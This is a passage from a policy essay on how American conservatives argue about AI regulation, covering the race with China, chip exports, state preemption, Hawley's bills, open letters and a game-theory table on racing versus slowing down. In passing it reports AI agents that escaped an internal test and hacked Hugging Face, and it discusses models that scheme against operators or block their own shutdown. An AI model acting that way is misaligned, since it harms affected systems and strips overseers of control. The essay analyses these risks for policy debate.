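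Glenn Beck used the argument on 5 June 2026 to defend data centres. In a clip collected by Media Matters, he asked listeners who did not want one in their county how they would feel about their grandchildren living "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China". Beck had also called for a ban on superintelligence. The two positions are consistent if the ban also binds China, but a ban that bound only America would leave Americans exposed to the Chinese AI he fears.

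Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former deputy director of the FBI, was more worried about cyberattacks. On 27 May he asked whether Americans would do nothing while China used advanced AI to break into their banks and water plants. He concluded that America had no choice but to build.

Bongino's version assumes less than Trump's. It requires only that attackers be better equipped than defenders, not that anyone have superintelligence or a lasting advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued similarly in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The argument is reasonable up to a point, because an AI that can find a security flaw for an attacker can also find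 it for the owner to repair. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and staying ahead of China offers no protection against an American system that its own developers cannot control.

### How long a lead would last

The history of the atomic bomb weighs against the first premise. America built the bomb first, in 1945, but this did not give it lasting control. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

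Supporters of the race can answer that a bomb does not help anyone design a better bomb, whereas AI already helps to build its successors. A country that was a few months ahead might then extend its lead every month. This makes the first premise much more plausible, but it also makes loss of control more plausible, because AI might improve faster than people can follow. That prospect alarmed Dario Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter.

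Trump said in September that America was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also thinks America is ahead, but says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

If Trump is right that the United States leads China in AI, the first AI capable of escaping human control will probably be American. Slowing down would then remove some danger, at least until China caught up, so the argument's conclusion is too strong. Its defenders can reply that a year's delay would only mean that China built such an AI first. Whether they are right depends on what researchers could do in that year.

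The second premise is easier to defend. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American restrictions will only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. But countries can misjudge their rivals. American physicists began work on the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944 American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign on grounds of conscience. China's AI programme is real, but the example shows that a race can continue after the reason for starting it has gone.

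### Walsh and Bannon

Matt Walsh objects that winning the AI race might not benefit Americans. "What good is it to win the race?" he asked on 14 May 2026, if Americans end up jobless and under constant surveillance. He can accept that China is dangerous and still argue that people value a national victory for what it protects, and that this one might destroy those things at home.

Beck would presumably answer that a foreign tyrant is worse than a domestic one. Americans can vote out a president who spies on them and sue a company that does, but they could do neither to the Chinese Communist Party. That reply is strong as long as American elections and courts still work, but Walsh fears that AI would enable officials and technology companies to ignore voters and judges.

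Steve Bannon accepts that China will not slow down voluntarily and proposes to force it to. "I want to shut it down," he told NPR in September. He said that America could end Chinese AI because "we give them everything", and could then "take our time" over regulation. Trump treats competition with China as a reason to put off regulation, while Bannon would cripple Chinese AI first so that America could regulate without falling behind.

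Bannon's plan depends on China being unable to replace what America withholds. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", which would give Bannon the time he needs. Trump is less sure, and pointed out on 20 November that "China makes chips too", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

His wish to expel Chinese nationals from American AI companies could easily backfire. NPR cites a study by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American companies or universities in 2019. Years later, 87 were still at American institutions. Expelling such people would hand their skills to China, as happened in 1955 when America deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom officials suspected of communism. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

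### The split over chip exports

People who agree that America must win disagree about whether to sell AI chips to China. According to The American Conservative, David Sacks and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, favor selling them. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Hudson Institute, two think tanks that are hawkish on China but otherwise friendly to AI, oppose it.

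Supporters of selling chips to China argue that Chinese developers who build on American chips come to depend on American hardware and software, and that their money pays for research at Nvidia instead of at its Chinese rival Huawei. They say that refusing to sell gives Huawei a captive market and a reason to improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls "a failure" in May 2025, largely because they had spurred Chinese competitors. He has a commercial interest in the sales.

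China hawks argue that America's greatest advantage is in computing power. A Chinese company with more chips can train stronger models and run more copies of them, and the Chinese military can use the results. In their view, selling chips to China gains Nvidia customers but makes America lose its lead.

The two sides define winning differently. Selling chips to China makes sense if winning means that most of the world runs on American technology, as most of it once ran on Windows. The sales are very hard to justify if winning means building the most capable AI first and keeping that lead permanently. Trump's slogan suggests the second definition, but his administration has allowed some of the sales.

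Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced that Chinese customers can buy under licence. Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it wants to develop its own. Hawks can cite this as evidence that sales will never make China dependent on American chips. Huang's side can reply that China learned from the earlier restrictions not to rely on American suppliers.

The administration is divided too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Four days later, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept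 selling none.

Restrictions also risk Chinese retaliation, which the hawks tend to mention less. When America eased its controls earlier, China suspended its own export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports.

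### Why researchers fear the race itself

Many safety researchers think haste raises the chance of losing control of AI, because a developer who expects to be overtaken has a reason to cut testing short or let AI do research that nobody has time to check. If the resulting system escapes control, it will not matter much which country built it, because that country would be harmed along with the rest.

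*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team decides how much care to take, and care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the care it took determines the chance of disaster. In the model, the danger can rise when there are more teams or when each team would more strongly hate to see another win. More surprisingly, it can also rise when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much safety it would have to sacrifice to catch up.

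Beck and Bongino give reasons for enmity. They may be right that a Chinese victory would be terrible, but in this model, the more strongly both sides believe this about each other's victory, the less care they take.

The hawks' best reply is that someone will build the AI anyway, and that a comfortable American lead is the safest option. A developer can stop to run more tests if it is far ahead, but not if a rival is close behind. Some safety researchers support chip controls for this reason. But the reply works only if the leader uses some of its lead to work on safety, and Trump said in September that America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

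### A race with invented numbers

Suppose America and China each choose either to race or to slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Each would lose 20 points in an AI disaster, so a 2 per cent chance of disaster lowers each side's expected score by 0.4. There is no risk of disaster if both slow down.

| | Both slow | One races: racer | One races: other side | Both race |
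|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before counting disaster | 3 each | 4 | 1 | 2 each |
| Risk of 2% if one races, 3% if both do | 3 each | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 each |
| Risk of 10% if one races, 12% if both do | 3 each | 2 | −1 | −0.4 each |

At the lower risk, America should race regardless of what China does. If China slows down, America gets 3.6 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, America gets 1.4 by racing and 0.6 by slowing down. China reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1.4, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Trump's argument that America shouldn't slow down alone is correct in this case, but an agreement to slow down that both sides could enforce would more than double what each gets.

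At the higher risk, America does best by matching China's choice. If China slows down, America earns 3 points by slowing down and 2 by racing. If China races, America loses 0.4 points by racing and 1 by slowing down. Slowing down is therefore the better bet when America thinks China is more than 37.5 per cent likely to do the same.

The two cases have the same payoffs before disaster and differ only in the probabilities. With these payoffs, racing after China has slowed down makes sense only if the risk of disaster with one country racing is below 5 per cent. Trump thinks AI will not destroy humanity, while Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance above 10 per cent. They could agree completely about what China wants and still disagree about whether to slow down if China does, because a dispute that sounds like one about strategy or patriotism is partly about the probability of disaster.

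The higher risk also shows why the claim that American restraint removes no danger is wrong. When China races, American restraint cuts the chance of disaster from 12 to 10 per cent. That reduction is worth 0.4 points to America, but America loses 1 point by slowing down, so slowing down alone is not worthwhile. It would be worthwhile if America's entry into the race added more than 5 percentage points to the risk.

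In the model, both countries are equally afraid of losing, and Beck would say that 1 point is far too high a score for life under Chinese AI. If falling behind scored −10 instead, then at the higher risk America would need to be about 92 per cent sure that China would slow down before doing so itself. Someone can therefore take the danger of AI very seriously and still refuse to slow down without excellent inspections.

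Walsh would instead lower the value of winning. If surveillance and lost jobs reduced it from 4 points to 2.5, slowing down alongside China would be best even at the lower risk.

The model's other omissions are harder to fix by changing a number. Each side chooses once, at the same moment, though real governments watch each other for years and can slow down gradually. The model leaves out Bannon's plan to stop the other side from racing, and the possibility that a leader would use a head start to take more care. It also treats each country as a single player, though American companies are racing one another as well as China. It assumes there is no risk if both countries slow down, but a third might carry on. Most importantly, nobody knows the probabilities, and the two governments may estimate them differently.

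### What America and China have told each other

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The previous one took place in May 2024, under President Biden (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

The two governments made the plan more definite when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. They committed in writing to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next exchange will be in November. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same text but calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed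 to use this term, but the Chinese list uses "AI".

Neither commitment requires anyone to slow down. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. An obvious case would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country by itself, because without a warning the victim might mistake the accident for an attack.

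Before Trump and Xi's next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that the dialogue there would involve sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In China's written account of the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account includes no remark about AI by Trump and does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

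American officials described more than that, but only in spoken remarks. Trump told reporters on 20 November that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not explain what they would be. At the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two remarks are compatible if he wants a deal between the two countries but no international regulator.

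Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should never start a major military operation by itself. VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The new understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide what counts as a major action or as enough human involvement. Without such a standard, even an officer who approved a hundred targets in a minute on a machine's advice would technically be involved.

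Xi's call for safety is weak evidence that China would slow down, because he asked for communication and coordination, not a pause. A country that is behind also gains when the leading country hesitates, and Trump said in September that unnamed opponents "want to stop our progress because we're leading".

Shared tests could matter more than shared declarations. If an American laboratory showed Chinese scientists how a model had escaped its controls, and they reproduced the result, both governments might raise their estimates of the risk. In the invented example, a higher estimate makes slowing down worthwhile. But such evidence may need to be kept separate from news of who is ahead, which could make the race more dangerous, according to Armstrong and his colleagues' model. Trump has shown little interest in sharing either, saying in September, "I'm not looking to open it up."

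## The policies each argument leads to

The five arguments imply different remedies, although people who hold different ones often support the same bill.

| Argument | Remedy it implies | Who on the right proposes it | Nearest proposal from safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence usurps God's role | Never build it | Matthew Walther, who would stop AI altogether; Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a conditional ban | A ban until scientists agree that it would be safe |
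| AI will put a few people in charge | Lawsuits against developers, jobs reserved for people, strong state laws | Josh Hawley; Ron DeSantis on state laws | Audits for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for more than one group |
| The warnings are false or self-serving | No new laws; companies police themselves | Donald Trump, David Sacks | None close; METR, which thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, still wants more disclosure |
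| Controlling AI leads to censorship and world government | No global authority, and at most narrow national rules | Peter Thiel opposes the authority; Samuel Hammond wants the narrow rules | Tests for specific dangers, such as help with bioweapons |
| Losing to China is the greater danger | Build fast, or hold China back | Trump and Dan Bongino want speed; Bannon wants to cut China off | Chip controls, with the time gained spent on safety |

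### The fight over state laws

Republicans are divided over preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. This is because the argument about China supports a single light national standard, while the argument about concentrated power supports leaving the 50 state legislatures free to act.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate version would have withheld federal money from states that regulated AI, but the two sides disagreed about how much. According to Insurance Journal (2025), those states would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill held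 $42 billion of broadband money hostage. It also lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the moratorium's opponents.

Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the push for the moratorium, tried to save it by agreeing on a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. The compromise collapsed, as Hendrix (2025) reports in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. Blackburn objected that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", adding the right's long-standing complaint about censorship to the concern for children. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

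Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Cruz voted with the majority only after his deal had failed, and he blamed "outside interests" for the failure, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

Trump then tried to override the states without Congress. In his order of 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and withhold part of the remaining broadband money from states that have them. He also directed two federal commissions to look for ways to use their existing powers to override state laws. He singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism in the order.

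The order directed White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Those exceptions cover much of what Republican governors want, but they apply only to the proposed bill, so the task force can still challenge a state's child safety law. The order does not exempt state laws against catastrophic risk.

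Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued soon after Trump signed the order that a president cannot repeal a state law by decree, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The pressure may still lead states to change their laws. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, and Butler's group says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

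Congress has not passed a preemption law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan outlined a version with "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month, Lau and colleagues report.

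### Republican states that resisted

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis has used some of the strongest language of any elected Republican. At a March 2026 event with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, he said "there needs to be a way to pull the plug" and warned against technology that would "supplant us as human beings". WLRN's *DeSantis heightens push for AI rules as bill falters* (2026) reports that the Florida Senate had just passed his "AI Bill of Rights" 35 to 2.

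The bill is much more modest than the speech. WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) explains that the bill would stop companion chatbots, which imitate friendship or romance, from talking to minors without a parent's consent. Chatbots would have to remind users that they are not human, and companies that broke these rules could face fines of $50,000. None of these measures would help anyone shut down a system that had escaped its developers' control. A state can more easily regulate a product sold to its children than how a company in California trains its models.

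The Florida House refused to take up the bill. Its Republican speaker, Daniel Perez, had said in December that lawmakers should not go against the president on national security, according to WLRN's *DeSantis and Florida's House Differ on AI Legislation* (2026). The Trump administration also contacted Perez to discourage the bill. DeSantis tried again with a special session at the end of April.

Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, made a milder case against the December order. He supported American leadership in AI but wanted states to keep a role in protecting children and families. Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, went further with a bill to regulate the most powerful models. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

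In February the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He won despite opposing the White House on AI, though voters may have had other reasons for choosing him.

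At a Washington conference in December, Fiefia said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He still plans to bring back his own bill, presumably because Congress has not acted.

### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

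Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It covers any AI system that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train.

The Department of Energy, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, would run the tests. Developers would have to take part and supply their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. Testers would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Some tests would be classified, and experts would try to break through the model's safeguards as a skilled criminal might.

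A developer that refused could not release the system to anyone outside the company, even as a free download. It would also pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. A company with tens of billions in revenue could afford the minimum of $365 million a year, so the fine's effect would depend largely on how far above the minimum a court went.

The bill does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer that took part and handed over what the department asked for could release a model that had performed very badly. The department would send the developer a report on the dangers and recommend ways to contain them. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would also have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It would have to prepare options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".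 The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Loss of control is one kind of adverse incident, and the bill defines it very broadly. The definition covers an AI that disables its own off switch, but also one that departs from its operators' rules in some trivial way, such as a chatbot that answers in English after being told to use French. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Almost every model would meet Hawley's definition, so it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone. It is more defensible as a basis for collecting data, since small failures may be early signs of large ones, but testers would have to separate the alarming cases from the trivial ones.

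The list of adverse incidents also includes "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The concern about scheming comes from safety research, while the concern about erosion reflects Hawley's fear for the common man. An obedient AI might still cause an adverse incident by putting every trucker out of work.

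The bill would miss some dangers. Its ban covers release outside the company, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from an internal test. Better training methods could also produce equally capable models that fall below the threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also criticizes the bill for providing no new money, and argues that its compulsory disclosure and fines already amount to regulation, although it gives the department no formal power to regulate. Hawley and Blumenthal openly want federal oversight. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing in a letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

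### Hawley's bills on liability

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He was tired of executives whose message was "the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wanted to treat AI as a product and make its manufacturer pay for the harm it caused.

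The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill applies existing law against hacking to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Someone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking would be liable. So would a developer that had reason to know its agent could hack but failed to take reasonable precautions. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and state attorneys general could go to court to stop them.

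Hawley had already sponsored a broader product liability bill with Dick Durbin of Illinois, described in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

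RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) likens the hacking bill to making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car for a getaway, and warns that heavy penalties would hold America back against China. The comparison works well when a person uses AI to commit a crime, but less well for the attack on Hugging Face, where the AI acted by itself. That would make it harder for the AI's developer to defend itself in court.

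Liability has a different weakness as a remedy for catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. A disaster that does $1 trillion in damage could already bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid one that does $10 trillion, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Hawley's approach could still help indirectly, by making companies fix the smaller failures that might lead to a large one.

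Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Hawley's hearing that the public needed more information about what advanced models can do, how well safeguards work and what agents have done wrong (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). His proposal could conflict with Hawley's, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet about an accident if disclosing it may give evidence to the people suing. Aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by giving some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, but Hawley might see similar protection for AI companies as letting Big Tech avoid responsibility.

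Hawley also rejected any exemption from antitrust law that would let AI companies work together. This conflicts with Dario Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown, because an agreement between rivals to delay new products could look like a cartel. Hawley reasons that companies that already have too much power should not be allowed to collude. Amodei fears that a company acting alone would fall behind.

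### Three open letters

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is the shortest and most sweeping of the letters Bannon has signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Beck and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore also signed.

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published its 33 principles, again with Bannon's signature. They cover human control, concentrated power, human experience, individual liberty and the responsibility of companies, and repeat the conditional ban. The list is broad enough that people with very different worries could sign it, such as a parent alarmed by chatbots and a researcher alarmed by self-improving machines.

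The May 2026 letter, organised by Amy Kremer's Humans First, came only from the right. According to Media Matters, more than 60 self-described "loyal allies of President Trump", including Bannon, urged the government to test AI models for security and decide whether to approve them. This demand is stronger than Hawley's bill in one way, because it would let the government refuse to approve a model.

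The October statement would require scientists and the public to agree before anyone could lift the ban on superintelligence, whereas the May letter would have Trump's officials approve the models it covers. A conservative who distrusts scientific experts may be more comfortable with the second arrangement, though that could change under a Democratic president.

### What the administration did

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine new models for cybersecurity risks before release. He had delayed it, saying he feared it would make America less competitive. Media Matters, citing other news outlets, reports that the delay followed a call from Sacks, who opposed regulation. It also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models like Anthropic's Mythos.

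The signers of the May letter got the testing they wanted but not the approval. Companies take part voluntarily, and by September the government had still not published the rules for its reviews. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups thanked Trump for his efforts but asked him to release the framework. Without it, outsiders could not judge whether the government was testing for dangerous abilities or just seeing the technology early.

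Ten days after the order, the administration cited national security and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, restricting their supply to foreigners. Amodei and officials had held tense calls but failed to agree on how to address the White House's concerns. The controls were binding and targeted a single company. They are hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic exaggerates its models' powers to win regulation, since the government treated two of those models as dangerous enough to restrict.

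The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, is voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports. The document is one page long and asks each company for four layers of protection:

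- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

These are much like the audits researchers recommend, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both could say they had complied.

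Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Blumenthal replied that a company could decide to stop being morally bound. The signatories did leave room to turn their promises into law later (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

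Fifteen days before the signing, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The June measures do not contradict that statement, because they were about hacking and national security. The accord is harder to reconcile with it, because a company has no reason to monitor a model's alignment unless the model might pursue goals that nobody intended, which is the third step of the researchers' argument for loss of control. Trump could accept that step and still deny that it leads to extinction, but he would then be disputing only the size of the danger.

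His policy is more consistent if his main objection is to laws that bind the president as well as the companies. In the week of the hoax post, he also said that the only guardrail AI needs is a smart president, NPR reports. He can offer companies an accord, restrict one of them on national security grounds, and change his mind about either. He has also talked of a ten-member committee on AI safety, without naming anyone to it. This flexibility is useful when technology changes quickly, but companies can't easily plan around it. People who fear that AI will concentrate power also have little reason to want the president to hold so much of it.

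### Bannon's regulator

Bannon wants the president to act immediately by executive order while Congress writes a law, NPR reports. He suggests modelling the regulator that would follow on the Atomic Energy Commission, which had far more power than most safety researchers ask for in an AI regulator. Congress created the commission in 1946 and gave it ownership of nearly all the country's nuclear material. Private companies could not own reactors until 1954, and then only with a licence. A close copy for AI would control the most powerful chips and models and decide who could use them.

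The commission also had to promote nuclear power while protecting the public from it. Critics complained that it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its licensing work to a separate regulator. An AI agency told both to win the race against China and to stop dangerous models would have the same conflict. This matters for Bannon because he expects AI companies to bend any rules in their favour.

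Researchers' proposals mostly leave AI in private hands. Outside auditors would check a company's models and safeguards. Painter wants incident reports so that other developers can learn from a failure. A conditional pause would stop development only when a model crossed an agreed danger threshold, and a treaty would hold other countries to the same rule.

Some Republicans in Congress already support the first and third of these. Under the FRONTIER Act as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, the Commerce Department would license independent assessors and could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, have proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut their systems down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)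 describes both bills. A shutdown rule is inexpensive and sensible, but it would work only if the system had not copied itself elsewhere or learned to prevent the shutdown.

Bannon's position is harder to reconcile with a pause or a treaty. He told NPR he wanted regulation without halting American development, although in 2025 he signed the statement calling for a halt to work on superintelligence. A treaty would require Chinese cooperation, but he wants to shut Chinese AI down.

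The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, released on 23 September is closer to the religious argument than anything Bannon has proposed. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the October statement that Bannon and Beck signed sets a condition for lifting the ban. A believer who thinks that building a greater mind is wrong in itself should therefore prefer the bill. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill.

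### Where the agreements would break

Government testing has the widest support. Researchers want to find models that deceive their overseers, Hegseth worries about hacking, and populists want somebody to stand up to the companies. These supporters would disagree as soon as a model passed. A researcher who trusted the tests could accept the model's release, but Hawley would still object if it put truckers out of work, and Walther would object to its existence. They might disagree earlier if officials used the approval process to enforce political opinions. Both Sacks and his critics on the left have reason to fear this after the 2025 order on "woke AI".

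DeSantis and Tegmark can appear on the same platform while Congress does nothing. Tegmark compared AI with medicines and restaurants, which need approval or inspection before they can serve the public. A strict federal law would give him much of what he wants, even if it overrode state laws. DeSantis might not accept such a law, because he also wants Florida to decide how its children use chatbots. Trahan's floor preemption would let them remain allies, since Florida could keep any rule stricter than the federal one.

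Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would disagree if the government wanted an exemption. Someone who mainly fears China could support banning private companies from building it and still want a secret national project, much as the Atomic Energy Commission built bombs while controlling everyone else's uranium. Researchers who fear loss of control would gain little from a ban that exempted the government, because a system that escapes from a government laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company.

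China hawks and some safety researchers both support chip controls. The researchers want time to make AI safe, so they could offer to relax the controls if China accepted inspections and slowed down too. Bannon would then have to decide whether he wanted Chinese AI inspected or eliminated.

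## What right-leaning media report and what Republican voters think

Republicans who want to restrain AI and Republicans who want to leave it alone both claim that ordinary conservatives agree with them. Surveys partly support both. Most Republicans oppose a new data centre near their homes and see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, but only about a quarter see a high risk of human extinction. Conservative media pay more attention to other dangers, especially censorship and China.

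### The risks that news sites covered

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared how American news sites of different political leanings covered the risks of AI. The researchers collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out those that reported harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort it into one of seven categories. The model's sorting agreed closely with the researchers' own on a test sample of 300 harms. The collection included 7,893 articles from 69 American sites. The researchers took each site's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets.

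| Share of articles that mention each risk | Left-leaning sites | Right-leaning sites |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

An article could mention several risks, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent. Every article reported some harm, so the figures can't show which side was more alarmed about AI overall.

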